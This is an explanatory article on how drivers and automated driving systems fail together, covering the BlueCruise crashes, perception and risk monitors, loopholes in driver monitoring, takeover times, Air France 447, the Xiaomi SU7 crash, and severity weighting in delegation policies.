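The value of a backup depends on how often the person and the machine both miss the same hazard. Suppose each misses 1 hazard in 1,000. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 1 hazard in a million. But if the person misses a tenth of the hazards that the machine misses, both miss 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

The calculation is:

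chance that both miss = chance that the machine misses × chance that the person misses what the machine has missed

Separate tests of drivers and detectors cannot show how often both miss the same hazard, because that depends on which hazards each of them misses. To show by direct measurement, with 95 percent confidence, that both miss fewer than one in a million hazards, researchers would need to observe about three million hazards without a joint failure.

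### Why misses overlap

The same conditions often make a hazard harder for both the person and the machine to detect. Suppose 1 percent of hazards arise in thick fog, where each misses 5 percent, and the rest arise in clear air, where each misses 1 in 2,000. Suppose also that their misses are unrelated within each kind of weather. Each then misses about 1 hazard in 1,000 overall, and both miss the same hazard about 1 time in 40,000. That is about 25 times the rate if their misses were unrelated across all hazards, and 99 percent of these joint failures happen in fog.

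A machine that misses fewer hazards may not make the driver and machine any safer together. If its designers halve its misses only by enabling it to detect hazards that the driver would have noticed anyway, both will miss the same hazard as often as before.

Fog, glare and darkness weaken both human sight and cameras, and drivers and radar both have trouble recognising stopped vehicles on fast roads.

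Other causes affect only one party. Alcohol and phones impair drivers but not cameras. In Tempe, the automated system classified Elaine Herzberg as a vehicle as she crossed the road, a mistake that a driver who saw her would have been very unlikely to make. Some measures help one party and hinder the other. In track tests that IIHS published in 2025, the emergency braking on two of three cars often failed to stop for a dummy wearing reflective strips in the dark. These strips make pedestrians much easier for drivers to see, so someone who wears them may depend more on the driver and less on the machine.

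### When a pair beats its better member

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Pairs tended to do better than either alone when the person was the better performer, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to ignore the AI's advice.

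Most of those experiments involved decisions such as classifying images, in which a person saw the AI's suggestion and then chose one answer. Avoiding a collision is different because the person and the machine don't have to agree. If either can brake, the car fails to brake for a hazard only when both miss it, but it also brakes needlessly whenever either raises a false alarm.

Requiring two detectors to agree before the system acts increases misses, whether the detectors are two sensors or a person and a machine. Suppose a camera misses 5 percent of stopped cars, a radar misses 10 percent, and their misses are unrelated. If the system brakes when either sensor reports a car, it misses 0.5 percent of stopped cars. If it brakes only when both do, it misses 14.5 percent, more than either sensor alone.

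### The San Antonio crash

In two fatal crashes in early 2024, both the driver and the car's automation failed to respond to a stopped vehicle. Each crash involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system. On approved motorways, BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph (129 km/h), but they must keep watching the road.

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February, a man was driving one of these cars along Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, following directions to a charging station. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the centre lane. The Ford hit it at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) and killed the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford's driver nor its software had braked or steered away.

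The NTSB found that the road was straight, dry and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet (about 400 metres). At the Ford's speed, that gave the driver about 12 seconds. The Honda's hazard lights were probably flashing. Shortly before, another driver had changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda.

In the last five seconds, the Ford's driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he turned back to the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

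Investigators could not establish why the Honda had stopped. Its driver's intoxication may have contributed, as their blood alcohol level was about four times the legal standard for intoxication.

Investigators also could not establish what the Ford's sensors had detected, because the module that should have recorded this saved no data from the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power was the reason, although the car's hazard lights were flashing afterwards. The system may have missed the Honda, or detected something and not treated it as a threat.

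The driver had little protection against a stopped car. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph (105 km/h), because it worried that the car would brake suddenly for signs and bridges. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. Emergency braking had no such limit, but it required high confidence from the combined camera and radar data. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this kind to reach that confidence when approaching a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark.

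Even late braking could have made the crash much less dangerous. The NTSB calculated that hard braking from 146 feet (45 metres) away would have cut the impact speed from 74 to about 39 mph (63 km/h). According to crash data it cites, this lowers the risk of a serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision from about 76 percent to less than 1 percent.

### The Philadelphia crash

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was using BlueCruise on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. She was travelling at about 72 mph (116 km/h) through roadworks with a limit of 45 mph (72 km/h). A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of the two stopped cars died, one while standing in the road and the other while getting out of his car.

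This time the car recorded two seconds of sensor data before the impact:

| Seconds before impact | What the combined camera and radar data showed |
|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 | A moving vehicle 71 metres ahead and about 5 metres to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | No vehicle |
| 0.4 | A stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead |
| 0.2 | A stationary vehicle 8 metres ahead |
| 0 | A stationary vehicle at the point of impact, and a request to warn the driver |

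The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars and lost control. The stationary one was the Elantra. The system rated its confidence in that detection at 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5. The camera alone never detected a threat, so the NTSB thinks that the late detection came from the radar and that radar alone was not sufficient for the system.

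By then, full braking at 7 metres per second squared for the last 0.4 seconds would have slowed the car by only about 10 km/h. The failure that mattered was the lack of any detection for more than a second before that.

The curve of the road allowed a view of the Elantra for at least five seconds at the Ford's speed, though the Genesis may have blocked that view for part of the time. At the speed limit, the view would have lasted 7.9 seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to detect the hazard and at least begin to avoid it.

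The driver was looking ahead but not paying attention. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08, and tests also found the active ingredient of cannabis. A picture from the car's interior camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators never got access to the phone, so they could not confirm that she was using it.

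### Why the backups failed together

Besides the driver, each Ford had three automatic layers of protection: cruise control that could slow for traffic, a collision warning and emergency braking. All three relied on the same forward camera and radar, so one missed detection could make them all fail. They therefore gave much less protection than three independent backups would have.

The drivers' failures also depended on the machine. The NTSB blamed both crashes partly on overreliance, meaning the drivers stopped watching because the car was driving well. It cites studies in which people using partial automation spent more time on other activities than people driving manually. In one survey of owners, the share who felt comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 percent across manufacturers.

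Overreliance can cause the driver and the system to fail at once. Drivers learn over thousands of ordinary miles that the system copes on straight, quiet roads, which is also where they least expect a stopped car. Their attention may therefore be lowest when they approach a stopped car there, a hazard the cruise control is designed not to respond to.

Two crashes cannot show how often this happens, or that either driver would have behaved better without BlueCruise. People also drink, text and look at maps while steering for themselves. The official records are also too incomplete to settle either question. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. Its cars did not automatically send the company an alert when an airbag went off with BlueCruise in use.

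In letters to the government and Ford in April 2026, the NTSB (2026) recommended changes to both the machine and the monitoring of the driver:

- Ford should keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, since drivers could switch it off. It should also limit how far above the speed limit the car can travel. Ford's optional speed-limiting cruise control allowed up to 20 mph (32 km/h) over, and BlueCruise worked without it.
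- NHTSA should require cars with partial automation to record what their systems were doing before a crash and to notify the manufacturer.
- Ford and NHTSA should see to it that driver monitoring counts repeated short glances, distinguishes the road from a phone held in front of it, and alerts drivers sooner.
- The Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for partial automation, including top speeds that match what the systems can handle.

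The NTSB can only recommend, so none of these changes is binding unless regulators or Ford adopt them.

### Can a machine flag its own failures?

A machine cannot report an object it has not detected, but it can sometimes detect that its information is unreliable. Engineers have tried several methods of detecting this.

An uncertainty estimate measures how much a program's answers vary for the same input. One method, called Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same neural network repeatedly with random parts of it switched off. Another trains several networks separately and compares their answers. If one answer places a cyclist in the car's lane and another places the cyclist on the pavement, the disagreement is a reason for the car to slow down. But if every answer misses the cyclist, there is no disagreement and the estimate gives no warning. Networks trained on the same pictures are likely to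 miss some of the same things.

Cross-checks compare different kinds of sensor, which have fewer weaknesses in common. If the radar detects something solid where the camera shows an empty road, one of them must be wrong, but the comparison cannot show which. Designers still have to decide what the car should do. In Philadelphia, an apparent disagreement between radar and camera counted as a reason not to brake. Designers could instead have the car sound a warning or ease off the accelerator, which would do much less harm than an emergency stop if the alarm were false.

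It is also possible to monitor the conditions instead of the objects. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, describe a program that learns in which kinds of weather, light and scenery a detector makes mistakes. It sorts past situations into groups, each with a typical example, such as a clear day on a city street with a certain image contrast. How well the current conditions fit a group is:

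fit = 1 / (1 + *d*²/*σ*²)

Here *d* is the distance between the current conditions and the typical example, and *σ* measures how spread out the group is. The fit is 1 for a perfect match, 0.5 for conditions one *σ* away, and 0.1 for conditions three *σ* away.

The program then counts how often the detector failed in each group and adds a margin for chance. If it failed in 2 percent of 400 pictures, the margin at 95 percent confidence is about 1.4 percentage points, so a cautious designer would assume a failure rate of up to 3.4 percent. On recordings of ordinary driving, the method improved safety more than other monitors did without making the car unavailable more often.

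Such a monitor cannot detect that the system has missed a particular pedestrian, but it can warn earlier. It can flag fog while the road ahead is still empty, whereas a disagreement about a stopped car may appear only in the last second.

### A monitor that learns which plans are dangerous

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor for software that turns camera images directly into a planned path. The monitor, a small separate network, uses the planner's internal data and the positions and predicted movements of nearby road users to estimate whether the plan will lead to a collision in the next three seconds. The researchers trained it on 700 recorded scenes and tested it on 150 others.

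A "collision" in this test was a planned path that came within one metre of a road user, not a real crash. About 7 to 8 percent of the plans met that definition. The table compares methods on UniAD, one of the four planners. The score is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen dangerous plan as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would score 50 percent.

| Method | Score |
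|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 64% |
| Checking whether the plan crosses other road users' predicted paths | 79% |
| Five separately trained planners, each checked in the same way | 82% |
| Learned monitor | 90% |

The general uncertainty estimate did worst, probably because uncertainty about the exact path is different from the risk of hitting something. The estimate can be high when the planner has two safe routes to choose from and low when it has chosen a dangerous one.

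Across the four planners, only 10.6 to 20.7 percent of the collisions involved an object that the planner had not detected. In the rest, the planner had detected the object but still planned a path too close to it, often because it had mispredicted where the object would go. In the Tempe crash, too, Uber's sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact. This is encouraging for monitors, because the system usually already has evidence of the danger. However, the recordings came from ordinary driving, and the share of undetected objects could be much higher in thick fog.

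A simpler version of the monitor read only the planner's internal data. With its alarm set to go off for 10 percent of safe plans, it caught a smaller share of collisions with undetected objects than of other collisions on all four planners.

False alarms are the main obstacle to using the monitor in a real car. When Xiong and colleagues allowed one false alarm every two minutes, the monitor caught between 34 and 54 percent of the dangerous episodes, depending on the planner. When they allowed one every 30 seconds, it caught 71 to 84 percent. A driver who heard 30 or more false alarms an hour would soon ignore them or switch them off.

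Real failures are rare, which makes this worse. Suppose a car's perception fails dangerously in 1 second out of 10,000, and a monitor catches 90 percent of those failures while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the other seconds. The monitor will raise about 100 false alarms for every real failure.

Alarms that trigger the brakes directly can still be useful. The researchers connected the monitor to UniAD in simulated emergencies and had the car stop whenever the estimated risk passed a threshold. Collisions fell from 63.9 to 23.7 percent of runs overall, and from 36.6 to 0.6 percent with stationary obstacles, but only from 85.2 to 55.6 percent with vehicles approaching head-on. Every run was an emergency, so the test could not measure the harm from stopping needlessly in normal traffic.

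Three seconds' warning also helps the machine more than it helps a person. A car at 100 km/h has to start braking about two seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle, which leaves the software a second to spare. A person who was looking elsewhere would need most of the three seconds just to understand the alarm.

### The inquiry into Tesla's system in poor visibility

NHTSA's investigation of the nine FSD crashes in poor visibility is largely about whether a system already in use can detect that its cameras are failing. Glare, fog and dust can also impair the driver's sight, so a driver who is alerted late may not see the hazard either.

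NHTSA has since raised the investigation to an engineering analysis, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles, the Associated Press reported in July 2026. An engineering analysis is normally the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall.

On 2 July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information and set a 12 August deadline for answers, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report that relies on the American news site Electrek. One request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA thinks may show what the company knew about the weaknesses of relying on cameras. The title alone does not show why Tesla removed radar or whether radar would have prevented these crashes.

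NHTSA also asked about a 2024 change in which Tesla turned the alert for degraded performance from red to yellow and removed its sound. Drivers who aren't looking at the screen can easily miss a silent yellow message, so they may not notice a failure in time.

The inquiry still appeared to be open in early December. The most recent account, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), mentions no recall or other outcome, but it is AI-generated and therefore weak evidence.

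### Can a machine notice that the driver isn't watching?

A driver monitoring system usually has a small camera facing the driver. Software locates the head and eyes, estimates the direction of gaze and assigns it to a zone, such as the windscreen, the central screen or the footwell. If the gaze stays off the road for too long, the car sounds an alert.

The two Fords gave a first alert once the driver had looked away for five seconds without a break. This was a message on the instrument panel, usually with a chime. If the driver still didn't look back at the road, the alerts became more urgent, and eventually the car slowed to walking pace or stopped.

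A 0.2-second glance at the road reset the count, so a driver could look at a screen for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without an alert. That driver would be watching the road only 4 percent of the time.

This loophole explains the failure in San Antonio. The system had alerted the driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, and he looked away for a total of 14 to 20 seconds in the last 30. But his last three looks at the screen each lasted no more than 1.6 seconds, so the system classified him as attentive until the impact. All three were also under the two-second maximum in NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices. Together they were dangerous because his glances at the road between them were too short for him to see that the Honda wasn't moving.

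The failure in Philadelphia had a different cause. The camera sat on the steering column, facing the driver, and did not capture anything between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. NTSB investigators had another driver in the same model look at a phone held at the top of the wheel, and the system consistently recorded that he was looking at the windscreen. In the crash, the system had classified the driver as attentive with high confidence.

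Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, now sets stricter requirements for its top ratings:

| Behaviour | Ford's system in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road needed to reset the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
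| Phone held near the top of the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

Under those rules, the San Antonio driver would probably have exceeded the limit for repeated glances, unless he had looked at the road for two seconds at some point between them. It is less certain that another alert would have made him put the navigation aside, since he had already received two.

IIHS introduced its own tests in March 2024 to measure how accurately a system tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a phone-shaped object in their hand, and whether a weight hung on the steering wheel can defeat it. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no such standard, though NHTSA presented early results from its research in November 2025.

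Even a perfect gaze tracker measures only where the eyes point. People can look straight at a hazard without noticing it, and a drunk driver may face the road for the whole journey. Ford's camera system was not designed to detect alcohol or drowsiness. The car had a separate feature that was meant to detect drowsiness from small variations in steering, but it required the driver to be steering, so it was unavailable whenever BlueCruise was on.

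Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to issue a rule by November 2024 requiring new cars to have technology to prevent impaired driving. NHTSA missed that deadline, and by the time of the NTSB's report it had not set a date for proposing the rule.

Monitoring the driver and the machine together would be more useful than monitoring them separately. If the driver keeps glancing away while the sensors are working poorly, the car can slow down before a hazard appears, which gives the driver and the machine more time to detect it. The Ford in Philadelphia did not slow down for the roadworks or shorten the time its driver could look away.

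## Can a person who has stopped driving take over in time?

Noticing that the machine or the driver is failing prevents a crash only if someone can still respond. In partial automation, the driver has to respond, and may have had nothing to do for half an hour. The delegation manager in the fog simulations was built on the assumption that the person could drive well from the next step, a tenth of a second later, but real takeovers take far longer.

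### What a takeover requires

Suppose a car is driving itself at 100 km/h while its driver reads messages, and the car sounds an alert because the lane ahead is closed. The driver has to notice the alert, look up at the road, work out where the other vehicles are, choose between braking and changing lanes, and get their hands and feet to the controls. If they steer, they also have to steady the car after the first turn of the wheel.

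Takeover time usually means the time from the alert, or the appearance of the hazard, to the driver's first deliberate input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) counts an input once the driver has turned the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal by more than 10 percent. Takeover time doesn't measure whether the input is safe, so a driver who swerves into the next lane without looking can still have a short takeover time.

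### How soon people respond

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments, nearly all in simulators. The averages ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. A car at 100 km/h travels 76 metres in that time.

Much of this spread reflects how much time people had to take over. In the experiment with the longest average, drivers had a 60-second countdown and no reason to rush. The table shows how other circumstances changed the average within individual experiments.

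| Circumstance | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Driver is holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Driver had their eyes closed | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Driver is looking at something hands-free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Driver can anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |
| Driver is taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| Alert is a sound, not just a visual message | 1.41 seconds faster |

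The figures for closed eyes, anticipation and sound each come from five or fewer studies. Most of the experiments also tested the same people repeatedly, and practice shortens takeover times, so a driver facing their first emergency in years will probably be slower than these averages suggest.

Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. Some of the slower drivers may have been in no hurry. But Zhang and colleagues caution that crashes depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that they cannot establish from their results how much notice is safe.

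### Steadying the car

After automation switches off, drivers take much longer to drive well again than to touch the controls. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) reports on 37 drivers in a motorway simulator at about 70 mph (113 km/h). On one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. On another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. In both cases, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to settle into a steady position in the lane, by which time they had travelled more than a kilometre. They steered more steadily after the scheduled handovers, which they could predict.

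People may steer poorly after taking over partly because steering is a learned movement. *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, by Russell, Harbott and colleagues, reports that people in a real car steered less accurately after a handover if the car responded to the wheel differently from when they last drove it. A driver who last steered in town and takes over on a motorway faces such a change, because the same turn of the wheel moves a fast car sideways much more sharply.

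The largest set of real takeovers comes from *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026). Wang and Zhou gathered 16,446 recordings from 364 drivers and picked out 2,031 in which the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 percent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before.

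That sounds worse than it is. If the gap is *s*, the closing speed is *c*, and the driver brakes harder than the vehicle ahead by *b*, the time to collision changes at a rate of:

−1 + *sb*/*c*²

Suppose the gap is 40 metres, the closing speed is 10 metres per second and *b* is 2 metres per second squared. The time to collision starts at 4 seconds and falls for about a second, to 3.9, before it rises. The gap stops shrinking at 15 metres, so a falling time to collision doesn't prove that the driver braked badly. Wang and Zhou estimate that about three quarters of these conflicts were over within five seconds.

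The recordings are also biased in the drivers' favour because they include only people who took over. They would leave out a driver who never noticed the stopped car.

### Drivers who watched and still crashed

Looking at the road is not enough if the driver expects the car to deal with whatever is on it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reported test-track experiments on this, and *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed 76 of the drivers in detail.

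Each participant supervised a Volvo for 30 minutes as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat secretly drove the Volvo, so the "automation" was almost flawless. The researchers had told participants that the system had limits, including with objects in the lane, and that they must step in when necessary. If they looked away too long or too often, the car reminded them to watch the road.

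Then the car in front swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary object about 60 metres ahead, either a garbage bag or an inflatable car. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. Stopping from 70 km/h with full braking at 7 metres per second squared takes 27 metres, so the driver had about 1.7 seconds to start braking. Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit the object. They were looking at it when they did, and some never put their hands on the wheel.

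Almost all the people who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Requiring people to keep their hands on the wheel did not change how soon they steered or how many crashed.

Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. But the researchers asked about trust after the event, and people who had just hit something may have rated their trust higher to explain why they did nothing. The drivers' failure to react is harder to dismiss. A driver monitoring system would have classified them as attentive.

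A newer experiment found a milder version of the same passivity. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), 48 people drove through a simulated town at 30 mph (48 km/h), sometimes by hand and sometimes with hands-off automation that they knew could not detect hazards. When driving by hand, most people responded to a pedestrian walking towards the kerb before the pedestrian became a danger, but with the automation on, they tended to wait until the danger was real. Part of the delay may have come from the instructions to keep the automation on as much as possible.

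### Why attention fades

In the 1940s, after British radar operators on long watches had begun to miss submarines, the psychologist Norman Mackworth tested how well people keep watch over time. He sat them in front of a blank clock face for two hours. A pointer moved one step each second and occasionally jumped two, and they had to report the double jumps. They missed about 15 percent in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

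A road is more interesting than Mackworth's clock, so drivers might do better. Lee and colleagues describe a 40-minute simulator study in which people pressed a button whenever they detected a hazard. People supervising automation did about as well overall as people driving by hand, but their ability to tell hazards from harmless events declined faster during the drive than the manual drivers' did.

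In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for rare failures. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice and an up-to-date understanding of the situation, which someone who hasn't been doing the work may lack. People also tend to have to take over in abnormal conditions, when the job demands more skill than usual.

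Economists have recently added an argument about motivation. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, whose work Knowledge at Wharton summarises, point out that checking an AI system takes effort and almost never finds an error if the system is almost always right. Employers who want vigilance must therefore pay more for it as the system improves. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove more generally, in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final result, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's errors disappear.

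A simple case shows why. Suppose a worker who puts in effort *e*, between 0 and 1, catches that share of the AI's errors, and that the effort costs the worker *e*²/2. The AI errs with probability *p*, and the worker earns *R* for each correct result. Effort then earns an extra *Rpe*, and the worker does best by choosing:

*e* = *Rp*

To get the worker to catch half the errors, the employer must pay 5 per result if the AI errs 1 time in 10, and 500 if it errs 1 time in 1,000.

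Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying the worker a bonus *b* for each one caught. If a share *ρ* of the tasks contains a planted error, the bonus alone produces an effort of *ρb*, no matter how good the AI is. With errors planted in 5 percent of tasks, a bonus of 10 is enough to get the worker to catch half of the errors.

The model describes paid checkers, so it fits test-car operators better than private drivers, who risk their own lives by not watching. Still, private drivers face a similar choice, because watching the road means not reading a message or enjoying the view, and the benefit of watching shrinks each time the car improves. The remedy is also hard to use in cars, because a car cannot safely simulate missing a pedestrian in traffic. It could prompt the driver to respond to harmless signals, but a driver can press a button on cue without understanding what is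 happening on the road.

### Air France 447

Professional pilots train for takeovers, and at cruising height they usually have more time to take over than a driver would. On 1 June 2009, their training and the extra time were not enough for the crew of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris.

The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were in charge at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

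One of the copilots took the controls almost at once and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. Within a minute of the disconnection it had begun to stall, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, and a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Another alarm rang for 34 seconds and, in investigators' words quoted by News Tribune, "saturated the aural environment within the cockpit". The pilot couldn't tell whether the aircraft was flying too slowly or too fast.

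The probes cleared within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft later slowed so much that its computers rejected the speed readings and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning came back. The captain returned to the cockpit but could not work out what was happening either. According to Flight Safety Foundation, the aircraft hit the Atlantic about four and a half minutes after the trouble began. All 228 people on board died.

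*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, traced the crash to causes including the iced probes and the pilots' inappropriate control inputs. Neither copilot had called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which essentially means holding a known nose angle and engine power until the readings return. Neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude.

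The machine had detected its own perception failure and handed over promptly, and a pilot responded within seconds, but without understanding the situation. More time would have helped only if it had brought better information. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings to ice and flown on safely, so the takeover was possible. But in those cases too, safety depended on whether someone who had been watching an autopilot could make sense of a sudden burst of contradictory alarms.

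### The Xiaomi crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car was using partial automation on an expressway in Anhui province, China. Roadworks had closed the carriageway and diverted traffic to the opposite side. The car hit a concrete barrier and caught fire, killing three university students.

Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data, which Gizmochina's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 crash kills three* (2025) reproduces:

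| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Automation switched on; speed 116 km/h |
| 22:44:24 | Car detects an obstacle, warns the driver and begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes control, turns the wheel 22 degrees left and brakes at 31 percent |
| 22:44:26 | Wheel is 1 degree right; braking at 38 percent |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Car hits the barrier at about 97 km/h |

News reports gave different timings for these seconds. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) gives "no more than three seconds" between the warning and the driver taking control, while KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* puts the impact three seconds after that. In Xiaomi's timeline, the driver took over about one second after the warning, and the impact followed one to three seconds later.

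So the driver responded much faster than the average in the simulator studies. But at 116 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared must start braking about 2.3 seconds before reaching an obstacle. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond would need a warning 3.8 seconds ahead, and this one came two to four seconds ahead. Even a driver who responded well might not have stopped in time, though harder braking would have reduced the speed of the impact.

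The driver was supposed to be watching the road throughout. Fortune (2025) reported that the car had earlier given an alert because the driver apparently wasn't holding the wheel. An attentive driver might have noticed the roadworks before the car did, but the timeline does not show where the driver was looking or how visible the closure was. The timeline also comes from the manufacturer, which benefits if the public concludes that a person was driving at the moment of impact. A person was formally driving then, so a crash count that included only cars still under automated control at impact would leave this crash out.

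A fatal crash involving a Xiaomi SU7 led Chinese regulators to tighten their rules for driver assistance, according to the OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025).

### Longer notice

Defenders of takeovers can reply that these cases show the danger of late or confusing handovers, and that designers can give people more time. Some cars on sale give drivers very little time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars that drifted out of their lanes at the limits of their steering systems. One alerted the driver to take over 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before.

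Researchers have recommended giving drivers anywhere from 5 to 15 seconds of warning. Liang and colleagues calculated that drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over and another 6 seconds to assess the road and act, based on the studies that reported both times. They propose that the car predict how long its current driver will need and add a margin, so that someone holding a phone gets an earlier request than someone watching the road. But drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm if they can't see a reason for it.

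Level 3 systems are designed to give drivers notice before they have to take over. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers such systems on motorways at up to 130 km/h, a driver normally has at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins slowing to a stop. During that time, the system keeps driving and must brake for sudden hazards.

Ten seconds is ample time for most drivers in the simulator studies to take over, but a car travels far in that time. The table compares that distance with the distance the car needs to stop by itself, assuming it reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared.

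| Speed | Distance covered in 10 seconds | Distance needed to stop without the driver |
|---|---|---|
| 80 km/h | 222 m | 46 m |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 69 m |
| 120 km/h | 333 m | 96 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 111 m |

At 130 km/h, the system would have to recognise a stopped car from 361 metres away to give the driver 10 seconds' notice. At that distance, each sweep of a lidar with pulses 0.2 degrees apart would put only one or two points on the back of the car. If the system first recognised the car at 200 metres, it could give only 5.5 seconds' notice, but it could stop by itself with almost 90 metres to spare.

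Notice periods therefore suit limits that the car can predict, such as a motorway exit, the end of the mapped road or reported roadworks. The car has to act alone when an obstacle appears without warning.

### Gradual transfer

Another proposal is to hand over control gradually. The car could combine the driver's steering commands with the machine's, as some shared-control designs do, and reduce the machine's share from 100 percent to zero over several seconds. The driver would get used to the steering while the machine was still correcting mistakes. That should help with the unsteadiness that Merat and colleagues measured, particularly if the driver expects the handover.

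Gradual transfer of steering helps only while the machine's perception is sound. If the car is handing over because it can no longer detect the lane, it may steer the wrong way while it still shares control. Gradual transfer also doesn't help a driver who can steer well but hasn't realised anything is wrong, like those who watched the Volvo drive into a garbage bag.

Some drivers will not respond, however much notice they get. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulated car that lets its driver sleep in a reclined seat, then raises the seat and sounds an alarm when the driver has to take over. If the driver hasn't done so after 30 seconds, the car stops. A car that can do this safely doesn't depend on the takeover to prevent a crash. But on a motorway, the only place to stop may be a traffic lane, where the car becomes the same kind of hazard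 that the BlueCruise drivers failed to avoid.

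## How should a delegation policy weigh failures of different severity?

Some failures will happen however a car divides control between the person and the machine, and some will hurt people far more than others. A driver, human or machine, who often dents bumpers may be a better choice than one who seldom crashes but sometimes kills. A delegation policy can account for this only if it penalizes deaths more than dents, and many published policies do not weight failures by severity.

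### What a flat penalty allows

In the 2023 fog simulations by Fuchs and colleagues, a safe trip through the T-intersection scored about −67 and a crash about −184. The manager lost one point per time step, so a crash lowered its score as much as 117 extra steps would. At the simulator's example step of 0.1 seconds, that is about 12 seconds of delay. Fuchs and colleagues do not make this comparison, which comes from subtracting one of their scores from the other.

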